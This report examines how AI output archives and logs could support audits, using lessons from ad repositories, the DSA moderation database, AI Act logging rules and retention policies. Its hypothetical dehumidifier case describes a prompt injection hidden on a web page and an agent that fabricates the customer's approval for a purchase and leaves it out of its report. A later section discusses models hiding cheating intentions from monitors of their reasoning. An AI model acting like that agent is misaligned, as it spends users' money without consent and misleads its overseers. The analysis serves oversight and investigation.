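| Instagram, TikTok | 83% each | 74–90% |
| Pinterest | 87% | 79–93% |
| AliExpress | 99% | 95–100% |
| YouTube, LinkedIn, Snapchat, X | 100% each | at least 97% |

These 95% ranges assume that the captured ads were typical of each platform. The test gave no usable result for three other services. Mozilla had trouble matching any of the Booking.com ads to an entry, could not run the test on Zalando, and could not always tell which of several identical entries on Apple's App Store was the ad it had seen.

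An ad that Mozilla failed to find was not necessarily missing. Some Google ads take 48 to 72 hours to appear in the repository. Google also assembles some search ads from interchangeable pieces of text, so the version a user saw may differ from the version on file. The test therefore measured how many ads an outsider could find the next day, which is a lower bound on how many the repository contained. It did not check whether political ads had the correct label.

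ÖIAT ran a similar comparison in spring 2026. It assessed Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat against 13 criteria drawn from the DSA and searched each platform's repository for ads that had appeared in its feed. None of the four repositories reliably returned the ads that users had seen. ÖIAT could not find most of the ads in Snapchat's repository, where Mozilla had found every ad two years earlier. Its brief gives no counts, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but a good result one year does not guarantee a good result later. ÖIAT recommends regular independent checks of completeness, and AI archives should have them too.

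### Estimating what is missing from two lists

The same kind of comparison can show how many records exist in total, as it did for press and official lists of incidents. Suppose outsiders independently collect 200 chatbot answers about medicines. The company's archive contains 800 such answers from the same period, including 120 of the outsiders' 200.

- The archive's coverage is 120 ÷ 200, or 60%.
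- The total number of answers is 800 ÷ 0.6, or about 1,333.
- About 533 answers are missing from the archive, although the outsiders have seen only 80 of them.

Allowing for sampling error alone, coverage could be anywhere from roughly 53% to 67%, which puts the total between about 1,200 and 1,500. A larger outside sample would narrow these ranges.

The formula dates from 1896. *Measuring the undercoverage of two data sources with a nearly perfect coverage* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2021) sets out its assumptions for official statistics. The population must not change while the lists are being compiled. Neither list may contain duplicates or irrelevant items, and the matching must be free of errors. At least one list must give every item the same chance of inclusion, and one item's inclusion must not affect another's. An item's presence on one list must also not change its chance of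 being on the other.

Independence between the lists is the hardest condition to meet, and the numbers above can be badly wrong without it. Suppose there are 2,000 answers, 1,000 in English and 1,000 in smaller languages. The archive holds 650 of the English answers and 150 of the others, so its true coverage is 40%. The outsiders also work mostly in English, and collect 180 English answers and 20 others. If the archive holds 65% of those English answers and 15% of the others, the same shares as in the full groups, there are 117 English matches and three others. That is 120 matches out of 200, as before, so the formula again gives 60% coverage and a total of 1,333. The coverage estimate is too high because both lists favour English, so the outsiders rarely see the answers that the archive lacks.

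Doing the calculation separately for each group helps. English coverage is 117 out of 180, or 65%, which implies 1,000 English answers. Coverage of the other languages is 3 out of 20, or 15%, which also implies 1,000 answers. The total is correct, but three matches are too few to trust, so the outsiders would have to collect far more answers in the smaller languages. They would also have to know to separate the answers by language. A difference nobody thought of, such as between free and paying users, would still distort the result.

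Researchers can also underestimate an archive's coverage if they deliberately look for items they expect it to lack, or if they fail to match items it does contain. Chatbot answers should be easier to match than Google's variable ads, because an outsider can save the exact text and time, and long answers seldom repeat word for word. Matching a one-word answer would require a conversation ID.

### Full logs, random samples and filters

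An AI company could archive every output, a random sample of outputs, or only those that a filter flags.

Only full logging is certain to capture the warfarin patient's conversation before a court asks for it, but it is expensive and intrusive. "Every output" also needs a definition, which could leave out blocked answers, employees' own use of a model, or whole products. Full logging cannot cover open models that people run on their own computers. For open models, Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, would put the duty to report on the cloud services that host them, since most people will probably use a hosted version.

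An archive that contains only flagged outputs has the same flaw as Facebook's political label. The answer about warfarin and ibuprofen was wrong, but it was polite and relevant, so a filter for violence or self-harm would not flag it and the archive would have no record of it. Reviewers could use such an archive to count the filter's false alarms, but not its misses.

The best arrangement is probably to keep everything that the filter flags, plus a random sample of everything else, because the sample will include failures that the filter missed in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million medical answers in a month. The filter flags 20,000, and doctors confirm that 8,000 of these are dangerous. The doctors then read a random 10,000 of the unflagged answers and find five more dangerous ones. At that rate, there would be about 5,000 dangerous answers among all 9.98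 million unflagged ones, so the filter caught roughly 8,000 of 13,000, or about 62%. With only five cases in the sample, the number missed could be anything from about 1,600 to 11,600, but an archive of only flagged answers would provide no basis for an estimate.

The size of the sample should depend on the rarest behaviour that the archive is meant to reveal. If a behaviour occurs in a proportion *p* of records, the chance that *n* random records contain no example of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, this has to fall to 5%, which happens when *np* is about 3. The sample therefore needs about 3/*p* records:

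- 3,000 for a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 records
- 300,000 for one that occurs once in 100,000
- 30 million for one that occurs once in 10 million.

If reviewers find no example in 300,000 random records, the same formula lets them be 95% confident that the behaviour is rarer than about one in 100,000. Mozilla's "at least 97%" figure also comes from this formula, because 100 ads with none missing are consistent with a gap of up to 3%.

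These sample sizes are minimums. One example proves that a behaviour exists, but measuring its rate to within about 20% takes around 100 examples. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 records, that means sampling about 10 million records. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every example. If they miss half, the sample must be twice as large.

The archive should sample whole conversations and, for agents, whole tasks, because a user's gradual slide into delusion may not be visible in any single answer. Conversations from the same person tend to be similar, so reviewers would learn much less from 300,000 conversations with 1,000 heavy users than the formula suggests.

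### Counts need denominators

Companies often report counts of failures or removals without a total to compare them with. Meta told Reuters in 2025 that it had removed 134 million pieces of scam content. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* points out that no platform publicly reports how common scams are, so readers cannot compare Meta with its competitors. A large number of removals may mean that enforcement is good or that scams are common.

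A count can also include the same item many times. Facebook once announced that it had rejected about 3.3 million ads before a US election because the advertisers had not completed its authorisation process. Le Pochat and colleagues note that an advertiser could keep resubmitting an ad until it passed. In Hungary, one page that Voltsichina and colleagues followed ran 121 ads promoting only five videos. When a user asks for the same forbidden thing twenty times, an AI company could count one request or twenty, and its report should explain how it counts them.

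Two correct denominators can give very different impressions. The 116,963 political ads that Facebook missed were 4.5% of the relevant ads from clearly political advertisers, which measures how much political advertising escaped the label. They were also 95% of the relevant ads that those advertisers had failed to declare, which measures how well Facebook's detection worked. Similarly, if a chatbot gave a billion answers of all kinds and 4,000 were dangerous answers about combining medicines, the rate would be four in a million. If only two million of the billion answers were about combining medicines, the rate for people who asked such a question would be one in 500.

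An AI company should publish the number of uses for each product, model version, language and subject, as well as the overall total. Otherwise the average could hide a dangerous new version, or a company could seem to be getting worse simply because more people were using its product.

### Can AI transparency reports fill the gap?

Narayanan and Kapoor propose that AI companies publish regular reports on each category of harmful output. Each report would define the category, explain how the company detects it, state how often it occurred, and analyse how well filters and other measures worked. For example, software could pick out conversations about medicine, and experts would judge which answers were wrong. Bommasani and colleagues would add a uniform set of 100 indicators and clear statements of how companies calculated each figure.

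These proposals would improve on scattered announcements by giving readers rates instead of counts and making companies easier to compare. But records kept in voluntary formats can be very incomplete. In the 2025 Dutch election, advertisers reported their own campaigns under the new EU rules. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025), an opinion article by a researcher who tracks such ads, found that only 43 of 65 campaigns named the media channels they had used.

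A well-designed report would still require readers to trust the company's figures. If a company reports one dangerous medical answer in 10,000, outsiders cannot recompute the figure because they have neither the sample nor the reviewers' decisions. Those decisions can require a lot of judgement. Three of the researchers on the Facebook audit tried to apply the company's own definition of a political ad, and could not agree on 23% of the 300 ads that Facebook had detected. A company that settled every borderline case in its own favour could report a much lower rate without falsifying anything.

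A company should keep the sample behind each published figure, along with the instructions to reviewers and their decisions, so that an independent reviewer can judge some of the same conversations again. This would check the company's judgements, but showing whether the sample was random would require a test from outside the company.

### Planting test queries

Outsiders can test a company's archive for gaps by asking its chatbot their own questions, since they can't collect other users' answers. A tester opens ordinary accounts, sends a set of queries, saves each answer with its time, and later checks whether the archive contains it. The saved answers form the outsiders' list in the two-list comparison, and they contain nobody's private information.

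*Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) describes a team that submitted its own ads to Facebook and Google around the 2018 US elections. The ads promoted events and places that a reviewer might mistake for political ones, such as Veterans Day and national parks. Facebook wrongly prohibited 10 of 238 ads, or 4.2%, and Google prohibited none. This audit tested the companies' decisions rather than their archives, but Mozilla has suggested a similar test for archives. It found X's historical ad data nearly impossible to test without already knowing the advertiser, country and dates, and said that buying an ad might make a test feasible.

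Planting 300 queries would be a reasonable start for testing an archive that is supposed to be complete. If all 300 are there, coverage of that kind of query is probably at least 99%. Testers would need more for an archive that is supposed to keep a random 1% of conversations. If they planted 10,000 conversations, about 100 should appear, and chance would rarely produce fewer than 80 or more than 120. If only 40 appeared, the company's description of the sample would be wrong. Testers could also plant questions that tend to produce bad answers, to see whether those answers are less likely to enter the archive than good ones.

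The tests have to be unpredictable. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025), describes internal documents about how Meta responded when Japanese regulators began searching its Ad Library for scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan were using to find such ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. Soon they were finding none for days at a time. Meta later built keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

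Meta's spokesman replied that this was not misleading, because the scam ads had also gone from the platforms. That is a fair answer for the ads that staff deleted. But the regulators were treating their search results as a sample of all the ads on the platform, and Meta concentrated its clean-up on that sample. An AI company that recognised the test queries could likewise correct its answers to them, or take special care to archive those answers. Testers should therefore vary the wording of their queries, spread them across accounts, countries and dates, and keep them secret until the company has handed over the archive for that period.

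Planted queries measure an archive's coverage, but not how often real users encounter a failure, because testers choose what to ask. Testers also can't send queries to a model that only the company's employees use, or to one inside a hospital's private system, so regulators would need their own access to test those.

An AI output archive should have a published inclusion rule that does not depend on the company recognising a failure. It should keep all flagged and blocked outputs, a random sample of the rest, and the totals needed to calculate rates. Independent testers should regularly check its coverage. The DSA requires a full repository only for ads. Narayanan and Kapoor have proposed publishing rates of harmful outputs, and ÖIAT has proposed regular completeness checks for ad repositories. The recommendations to extend those checks to AI outputs, sample unflagged answers and plant test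 queries are inferences from the ad audits.

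## What each record must contain

An archive with an entry for every ad, decision or answer can still mislead people if the entries are vague, incomplete or wrong. Researchers could measure this in two large collections created under the DSA, the ad repositories and a public database of moderation decisions.

### Entries that exist but mislead

The DSA requires platforms to explain their ad targeting to both users and the public. A user who sees an ad can open a short notice, usually called "Why am I seeing this ad?", and the public can read an entry in the ad repository. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi et al., 2026) checked whether the two agree, using 48,511 notices that a browser extension had collected from volunteers in Germany. The study matched some of the recent ads to repository entries and looked in those entries for each reason given in the notices.

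Google's ad repository lacked 46.5% of the targeting reasons shown to users for 189 matched YouTube ads, and X's repository lacked 28.9% for 1,458 ads. Meta's repository, which discloses only age, gender and location, had those details for all 580 matched ads but omitted all 422 reasons based on a user's interests or behaviour.

These figures may understate the gaps, because the notices are incomplete too. The researchers ran 60 searches on YouTube from four new profiles, and 11 ads reached all four. Only the profile with personalisation and search history switched on got a notice mentioning search terms. The other three profiles' notices mentioned only the time of day and general location.

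The team also bought a YouTube ad campaign, targeted it only at France, and left Google's automatic optimisation on. Google's repository listed location, demographic information and "contextual signals", and attributed all three to the advertiser. Google's software may have chosen the last two, or perhaps nobody used them. Either way, someone investigating a discriminatory ad could blame the wrong party. An AI record can mislead in the same way if it lists an action without showing whether the user, the model or a company rule led to it.

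The other collection is the DSA Transparency Database, where platforms must file a "statement of reasons" each time they remove or restrict something. The database was an advance because transparency reports had shown outsiders little about individual decisions (*Automated Transparency*, 2024). Each statement follows a form with 35 fields. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the DSA calls for reasons "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" but sets no benchmark, so platforms decide how much detail to give. Most statements cite only a breach of the platform's terms.

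*When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined 1.58 billion statements that eight platforms filed between March and October 2024. In the last 100 days of that period, the platforms put an average of 41% of their statements in one catch-all category, "scope of platform service", compared with 43% in the database's first 100 days. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok left every optional field empty. The study also examined whether the 2024 European elections had caused eight surges in moderation. It could connect only one to them, a surge in LinkedIn's removals of comments, because LinkedIn had chosen the specific category for harm to elections.

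Other statements were wrong. On one day, TikTok filed more than 12,000 statements that dated its decision before the content was published. X reported that people made 99% of its decisions without automation and with no delay. This is implausible, especially since X's statements mostly concerned synthetic media, which is hard to detect by hand at scale.

New reporting templates in July 2025 did not solve the problem. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared 630 million statements in the database from the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own reports. YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contained about 170,000. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions that followed users' notices, but the database contained 1.76 million. Facebook and Instagram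 reported heavy use of automated moderation but marked no individual decision as fully automated. Different definitions may explain some of these gaps, but an outsider cannot tell which.

Part of the problem is the form. An early audit, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), noted that platforms had no explicit way to record action against an account. Two years later, according to Trujillo and colleagues, Meta was filing more than 75% of its statements under the content type "other", and all of those concerned accounts.

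*Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that the database is meant to provide transparency at scale and must exclude personal data, so readers should not expect to reconstruct individual decisions from it. An activity log that investigators read under controlled access can hold much more information.

### Matching records to causes

Ezell and colleagues ask companies for three kinds of information about an incident involving an agent: activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools the agent used. They also divide possible causes into three groups. System factors include training, the surrounding software and the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model). Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent found. "Cognitive errors" are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and the term does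 not imply a human-like mind.

Activity logs offer evidence on all three groups. If the log contains everything the model received, an investigator can check whether a web page carried a hidden instruction. The system prompt can settle other cases. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt. Anyone with the prompts from before and after the change could have checked that explanation.

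Some system factors can't be identified from conversations alone. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Even OpenAI found the cause hard to identify, and suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had combined badly. Logs would show the flattery, but investigators would need a record of changes to the training data and methods to have possible causes to test. They may also need access to the old model to rerun it.

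Tool information helps to distinguish a model's mistakes from failures in the systems it relies on. Suppose a customer service agent normally looks up a customer's past orders, but the order system sometimes receives too many requests and rejects the lookup, so the agent gives generic advice. Without the error message, an investigator would probably conclude that the model had ignored the customer's history.

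In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to list what a report of an attack on an agent should contain. Their list adds what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, who delegated each task, and how much freedom the agent actually had at the time. The table combines the two lists and adds some items that the ad and moderation records show are necessary.

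| Field | For a chatbot answer | For an agent run | What it lets an auditor decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A conversation ID that the user can also see | One ID that all the agents and tools share | Whether a complaint and a log concern the same event |
| Versions | Model, system prompt and settings | The same for each agent, plus tool versions | Whether an update introduced the fault, and whether a rerun is a fair test |
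| Full context | Messages, retrieved pages and stored memories | The same at each step, plus changes to memory | Whether false information or a hidden instruction reached the model |
| Output | The exact answer, and any draft that a filter blocked | Every message and the final result | What the user received |
| Reasoning text | The unedited text | The unedited text at each step | Which explanations to test first |
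| Tool calls and results | Searches and what they returned | Exact commands, responses and errors | What the agent did, as opposed to what it reported |
| Delegation | Usually none | Who gave each agent its task, and with whose permissions | Who started an action and who exceeded their authority |
| Timestamps | Time of question and answer | Time of every action | Which event came first |
| Safety filter decisions | Score, threshold and result | The same for each page and action | Whether a filter missed the problem or never ran |
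| Human approvals | Any review by staff | Who approved which exact action, and what they saw | Whether a person really agreed |
| Later corrections | New answer, notice to the user, dates | Refunds and reversals, with dates | Whether the company repaired the harm |

The level of detail matters as much as the list of items. An agent that operates a browser may leave a log of the screen positions it clicked, which is useless unless somebody can work out that one click was on the "approve" button. The record must show which tools the agent used, not just which were available to it. Approvals need similar precision. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) reproduces a requirement from OWASP, a software security organisation, that records of approvals include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome.

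Each record should also include the reason for any empty field. A blank filter field could mean that the filter found nothing, that somebody switched it off, or that the logging failed. The company should date each correction and add it beside the original entry, so that an auditor can still see what the company first believed.

Records of decisions that people and AI systems make together need further fields. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes recording when authority passes between them, whether the AI kept to its declared role, when a person checked its work, how they resolved misunderstandings, and who was responsible for the final decision. In hiring, an ordinary log might show that software ranked an applicant last and that a manager rejected her two seconds later. The manager's name would be in the approval field, even though two seconds is too short for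 a meaningful review.

### An unauthorised purchase

Suppose a woman asks a shopping agent to compare prices for dehumidifiers and tells it not to buy anything. The agent has her saved card details, and the shopping company's rules require her approval for any order. One review page contains a sentence in white letters on a white background, telling AI assistants to order a €189 warranty before they read the prices. The full log contains these entries:

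- **10:02:10** The woman sends her request.
- **10:02:41** The agent opens the review page. A filter checks the text for hidden instructions and passes it.
- **10:02:50** The agent's reasoning text includes "a warranty is needed to see prices".
- **10:02:55** The agent tells a second agent, which handles payments, that the customer has approved a €189 order.
- **10:03:02** The payment agent places the order, and the shop confirms it.
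- **10:03:20** The woman receives a price comparison that does not mention the warranty.

An auditor with this log can identify three faults. The filter missed the hidden sentence, the first agent passed on an approval that the woman never gave, and the payment agent accepted it without checking. Each needs a different repair. The auditor's conclusions become weaker as fields disappear:

1. Without the reasoning text, the auditor loses the best clue to how the first agent interpreted the hidden sentence, but can still establish what both agents did.
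2. Without the page text as well, the auditor cannot tell an attack from a spontaneous error. Visiting the page later may not help, because its owner may have deleted the sentence or may show it only to AI agents.
3. Without the filter's decision, nobody can say whether the filter failed or never ran.
4. Without the approval field and the message between the agents, the payment agent seems to have acted alone, and the company can suggest that the woman clicked "approve" and forgot.
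5. Without the tool calls, only the request and the price comparison remain. Neither mentions an order, so the log gives no sign that anything went wrong. The woman's card statement is then the only evidence of the purchase.

Several companies may each hold part of this record. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that when several agents share a decision, no single log captures the whole decision. The shared identifier in the table is meant to make those logs easier to join, provided every company uses it.

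Access also limits what an investigator can conclude. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels. White-box access covers the model and its training data. Grey-box access covers the records of its use, such as prompts, logs and tool calls. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside.

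They illustrate the difference with an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider, with white-box access, links the behaviour with high confidence to corrupted training examples. The advisory firm that uses the assistant has grey-box access and can show, with medium confidence, that a suspect document in its own database does not reproduce the behaviour and that its payment checks ran as configured. The regulator can show that the assistant behaves harmfully but not why, and by then the provider has updated the model.

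In the dehumidifier case, the shopping company could use its own logs to establish nearly everything in the list of events. But if it used another company's model, only the model's developer could find out whether training had made the model prone to follow instructions on web pages. A regulator with black-box access might have the woman's account, the card statement and a review page that no longer contains the sentence.

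Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the processors' memory go first, followed by the full context that the model received, which is usually lost when the request ends unless somebody logged it. Training data lasts longest, but the people who first notice the harm seldom have access to it. A regulator can request training data months later but can't recover a context that nobody stored, so companies have to record contexts routinely, before they know which runs will matter.

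### Can anyone trust the reasoning text?

A model's reasoning text may not show what drove its action. Ezell and colleagues cite research from 2023 on this limitation, and a 2025 experiment at OpenAI in which researchers penalised models for reasoning about how to cheat on a task. Strong penalties of this kind could teach models to hide such intentions while still misbehaving.

The objection is a good reason not to treat reasoning text as proof of guilt or innocence, but a weaker reason to leave it out of the record. In the same line of research, some models wrote about cheating before they did it, so the text can reveal misconduct that an investigator might otherwise miss. If the text doesn't mention misconduct, that is much weaker evidence that none occurred, because a model may act on a hidden instruction without mentioning it. The system documentation should therefore state whether training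 rewarded or penalised the reasoning text, so that investigators know how far to rely on it.

A rerun can test the explanation that the text suggests. Suppose investigators run the dehumidifier task 200 times with the page exactly as logged, and 200 times with only the hidden sentence removed. The agent orders the warranty in 62 runs of the first set (31%) and in none of the second, which puts the purchase rate without the sentence below 1.5% with 95% confidence. At most about one in twenty of the purchases in the first set would therefore have happened anyway. This is strong evidence that the sentence caused the original order, and it does not depend on the model's stated reasons.

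The test works only if the rerun matches the original closely. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list what can change the result, including the model version, settings, random seed, retrieved documents and state of the tools. Most of those items are in the table, and they matter more to this test than the reasoning text does. A company that kept the reasoning text without the full context would have a possible explanation but no way to check it.

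### What Article 12 leaves open

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging but specifies little about what each record must contain. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the logged events must be relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's own monitoring.

The Act lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. In the dehumidifier case, these fields would show when the agent ran, but not what it bought or why. Pustozerova and colleagues confirm that the Act's logging rules prescribe no specific fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation.

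Other parts of the Act may demand more than Article 12 does. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet the wording of Article 12 and still fail to support the human oversight that Article 14 requires. It considers Article 14 the stronger basis for demanding records that people can interpret. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reads Article 12 more broadly and considers ordinary system logs insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI share. That is a reasonable reading of the article's purpose, but a company could use the article's wording to defend a much less detailed log.

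Technical standards could settle the matter, but two were still drafts in spring 2026, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose author is developing a logging product. There is still time to finish them because a 2026 amendment delayed Article 12 until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Even after Article 12 takes effect, a general chatbot that answers a question about warfarin, or an agent that compares dehumidifiers, would probably not count as high-risk, so the logging duty would not apply.

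Companies should record the fields in the table for every archived answer or run, attribute each decision to the person or system that made it, and mark missing values as missing. The law will require only general logging, and only for high-risk systems. Most of the fields come from proposals by Ezell and colleagues and by Pustozerova and colleagues. The rules on attribution and missing values, and the extension to everyday chatbots and agents, are inferences from the failures of the ad repositories and the moderation database.

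## How long records are kept

Google and Meta each built an archive of political ads with years of data on spending and sponsors, and each decided when outsiders would lose access to that data. AI companies now likewise decide how long to keep chats and agent runs, and they delete many of them within 30 days.

### Two political ad archives

Google vice president Kroeber-Riel (2024) gave ten months' notice in *An update on political advertising in the European Union* that the company would stop carrying political ads in the EU. Google's notice about the archive was less reliable. In August 2025, its *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) announced that a dedicated report on EU political ads would close, but that past election ads would "remain publicly accessible" in the company's general ad archive, "subject to retention policies".

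On 28 September Liz Carolan, who writes an Irish newsletter on technology and politics, noticed that the ads were gone. 404 Media's *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries* reports that the tool no longer showed political ads from any EU country, past or present. Visitors could previously look up targeting and spending back to 2018. In November AlgoSoc still described the ads as deleted, and nobody appears to have reported since then that they were restored. Outsiders can't tell whether Google erased the data or only stopped displaying it. Anyone relying on the August notice would have seen no need to make a copy.

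Meta instead promised in 2018 to store political ads for seven years, so the oldest American ones reached the limit in 2025, according to *The disappearing ad library* by Who Targets Me, a group that monitors political advertising. The group expected removals to start in the UK in November 2025 and in the EU in April 2026, and to affect every country by 2029. On that schedule, ads from Britain's December 2019 election reach the limit in December 2026.

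Who Targets Me objects to Meta's seven-year limit because its own data had just contributed to a paper on the UK's 2017 election, and academics who studied the 2020 US election with Facebook had not yet published all their work. It also argues that keeping the ads would cost Meta almost nothing. Both points are fair, but Meta could argue that seven years is long enough for researchers to download what they need, and a known deadline is much better than Google's sudden removal because it gives them time to make copies.

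Records can also vanish when an advertiser leaves. In October 2025 Jim Gavin abandoned his campaign for the Irish presidency, and by the next morning his social media accounts were gone. Carolan, in The Irish Times' *Deletion of Jim Gavin ads shows we can't rely on big tech* (2025), wrote that Meta's library had shown 83 of his ads running on the Sunday, but then displayed a message that his page "did not run any ads about social issues, elections or politics" in the previous seven days. This is worse than a missing record because it would mislead a visitor who trusted the library.

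Article 39 of the DSA sets a shorter minimum for ads in general, requiring the largest platforms to keep each ad in the repository until one year after they last showed it. Google's archive keeps to that minimum for non-political ads, which it shows for 365 days, according to PPC Land's *Google adds political ads to Transparency Center*. An ad for a fake Christmas sale that last ran in December 2025 could therefore disappear in December 2026, when investigators would want to compare it with that season's scams. The EU's planned repository of political ads would keep each one for seven years after its last showing, AlgoSoc reports, and would put copies outside the platforms' control.

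### What AI law requires

The AI Act's main retention rule also sets a minimum. Under Article 19, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs under their control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Like the logging duty in Article 12, these rules take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

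A regulator could argue that six months is not "appropriate" for hiring software, since rejected applicants may take longer than that to discover discrimination. But Article 19 is subject to data protection law, which discourages companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A cautious company may therefore treat the six-month minimum as a maximum.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute. This duty begins only when a company has identified an incident, so it doesn't preserve logs that expired before anyone noticed the harm.

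Under China's rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, the duty to keep records also depends on the provider finding the content. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the rules as requiring deepfake services to remove illegal or harmful content, preserve records and report the incident to the authorities. The summary mentions no minimum period for keeping the records.

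### What the companies keep

The AI Act has no general retention rule for everyday chatbots, so how long a conversation is kept depends largely on the company's own terms. The table uses terms current in the second half of 2026, except for Anthropic's standard business terms, which date from June. The OpenAI entries come from that company's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its developer documentation. The Anthropic entries come from that company's *How long do you store my data?* for consumers, *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses, and *API and data retention* for zero retention, an arrangement in which the company stores no prompts or answers after responding. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers its consumer chatbot. In the table, "API" means the connection through which a business builds a company's model into its own product.

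| Service | Usual period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days. Longer for security or legal reasons |
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse | Some features store data until the customer deletes it |
| OpenAI, zero retention | No prompts or answers in those logs | Suspected child abuse images; some flagged content where OpenAI has restricted a customer's arrangement |
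| Anthropic, Claude for consumers | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to 2 years if flagged |
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged; transcripts of hosted agents until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic, zero retention | Nothing after the answer is sent | 30 days for the strongest models; up to 2 years if flagged |
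| Google, Gemini for consumers | 18 months, which users can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Temporary chats: 72 hours. Chats that staff have reviewed: up to 3 years |

Google has separate terms for work and school accounts. OpenAI lets administrators of business workspaces choose a retention period of at least 90 days, according to its app listing on Slack.

These terms give users a lot of control over their chats, which is good for privacy but makes the remaining chats a biased sample. People are probably more likely to delete an embarrassing conversation about a drug overdose than one about a recipe, so a researcher who draws a sample a year later would see proportionally too few conversations about overdoses.

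Keeping flagged records longer than others creates another bias. On the day a business customer's chatbot answers a question about warfarin, Anthropic's ordinary API logs may contain every answer. A month later, they mostly contain answers that Anthropic's safety system flagged, so the warfarin answer has probably been deleted.

Anthropic also keeps the safety system's scores for up to seven years, but the flagged conversations for only two. For the next five years, an auditor could count the system's flags but not check whether they were correct.

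Zero retention is harder still for outsiders, because the business customer may have the only copy. Anthropic ended it as a standard option for its strongest models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of small variations of a forbidden prompt until one works, and each looks like a minor failure on its own. OpenAI still offered zero retention for its frontier models in August, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*. OpenAI's alternative looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's systems or under encryption keys the customer controls.

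Anthropic's argument applies to accidents as well as attacks. One odd answer may look like bad luck, and a reviewer can recognise a fault only by comparing that answer with others. But 30 days is a short time for that comparison. Anthropic took about two months to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

### A harm noticed in month eight

Six months can also be too short. In a hypothetical case under the AI Act, hiring software ranks a woman last among 80 applicants on 10 January 2028, and the employer rejects her. A fault in the software marks down people with career gaps. On 1 March its provider releases an update that happens to remove the fault. The employer deletes the January log on 10 July, as the six-month minimum allows. On 12 September a newspaper reports that the software used to penalise career gaps, and the woman asks for her record.

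She is two months too late. The employer may still have her CV and the rejection email, but neither shows how the software scored her.

The surviving logs could also mislead a regulator, because a short retention period means the records from before a repair are deleted first. On 12 September the logs go back only to 12 March, so they all come from the repaired version. The employer could truthfully report that it had searched all its logs and found no sign of the fault.

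Keeping each applicant's log for as long as she can bring a claim would solve her problem. That period varies by country and type of claim, so a single number in the AI Act would not fit every case. The Act's wording, "appropriate to the intended purpose", allows such a rule, but somebody has to define it before the logs are deleted.

### Rerunning an old system

If the employer had kept the January log, it would show the woman's score, but investigators might need to rerun the old software with the career gap removed to find out why she got it. A fair rerun of a chatbot or agent depends on the old model, prompts and tools, and companies change all of these, often without telling outsiders.

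An AI system and its records can disappear at about the same time. OpenAI closed its Videos API, which let developers generate video, on 24 September 2026. The earlier documentation gave developers 48 hours to download a video, after which OpenAI kept it for 30 days to check for abuse. On that schedule, OpenAI's ordinary copies of even the last videos would have expired by late October. Someone who discovered a damaging fake in December could not use the public API to try to reproduce it, and would probably have no stored original to compare it with.

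Companies can prevent part of this by keeping the weights of retired models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models that it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. This is valuable because nobody can reconstruct lost weights from a log. But the promise is voluntary, and stored weights don't by themselves give an investigator a working system or permission to use it.

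Storage cost is a poor reason to delete model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. System prompts take up almost no space, so a company could keep every version and the dates it was in use.

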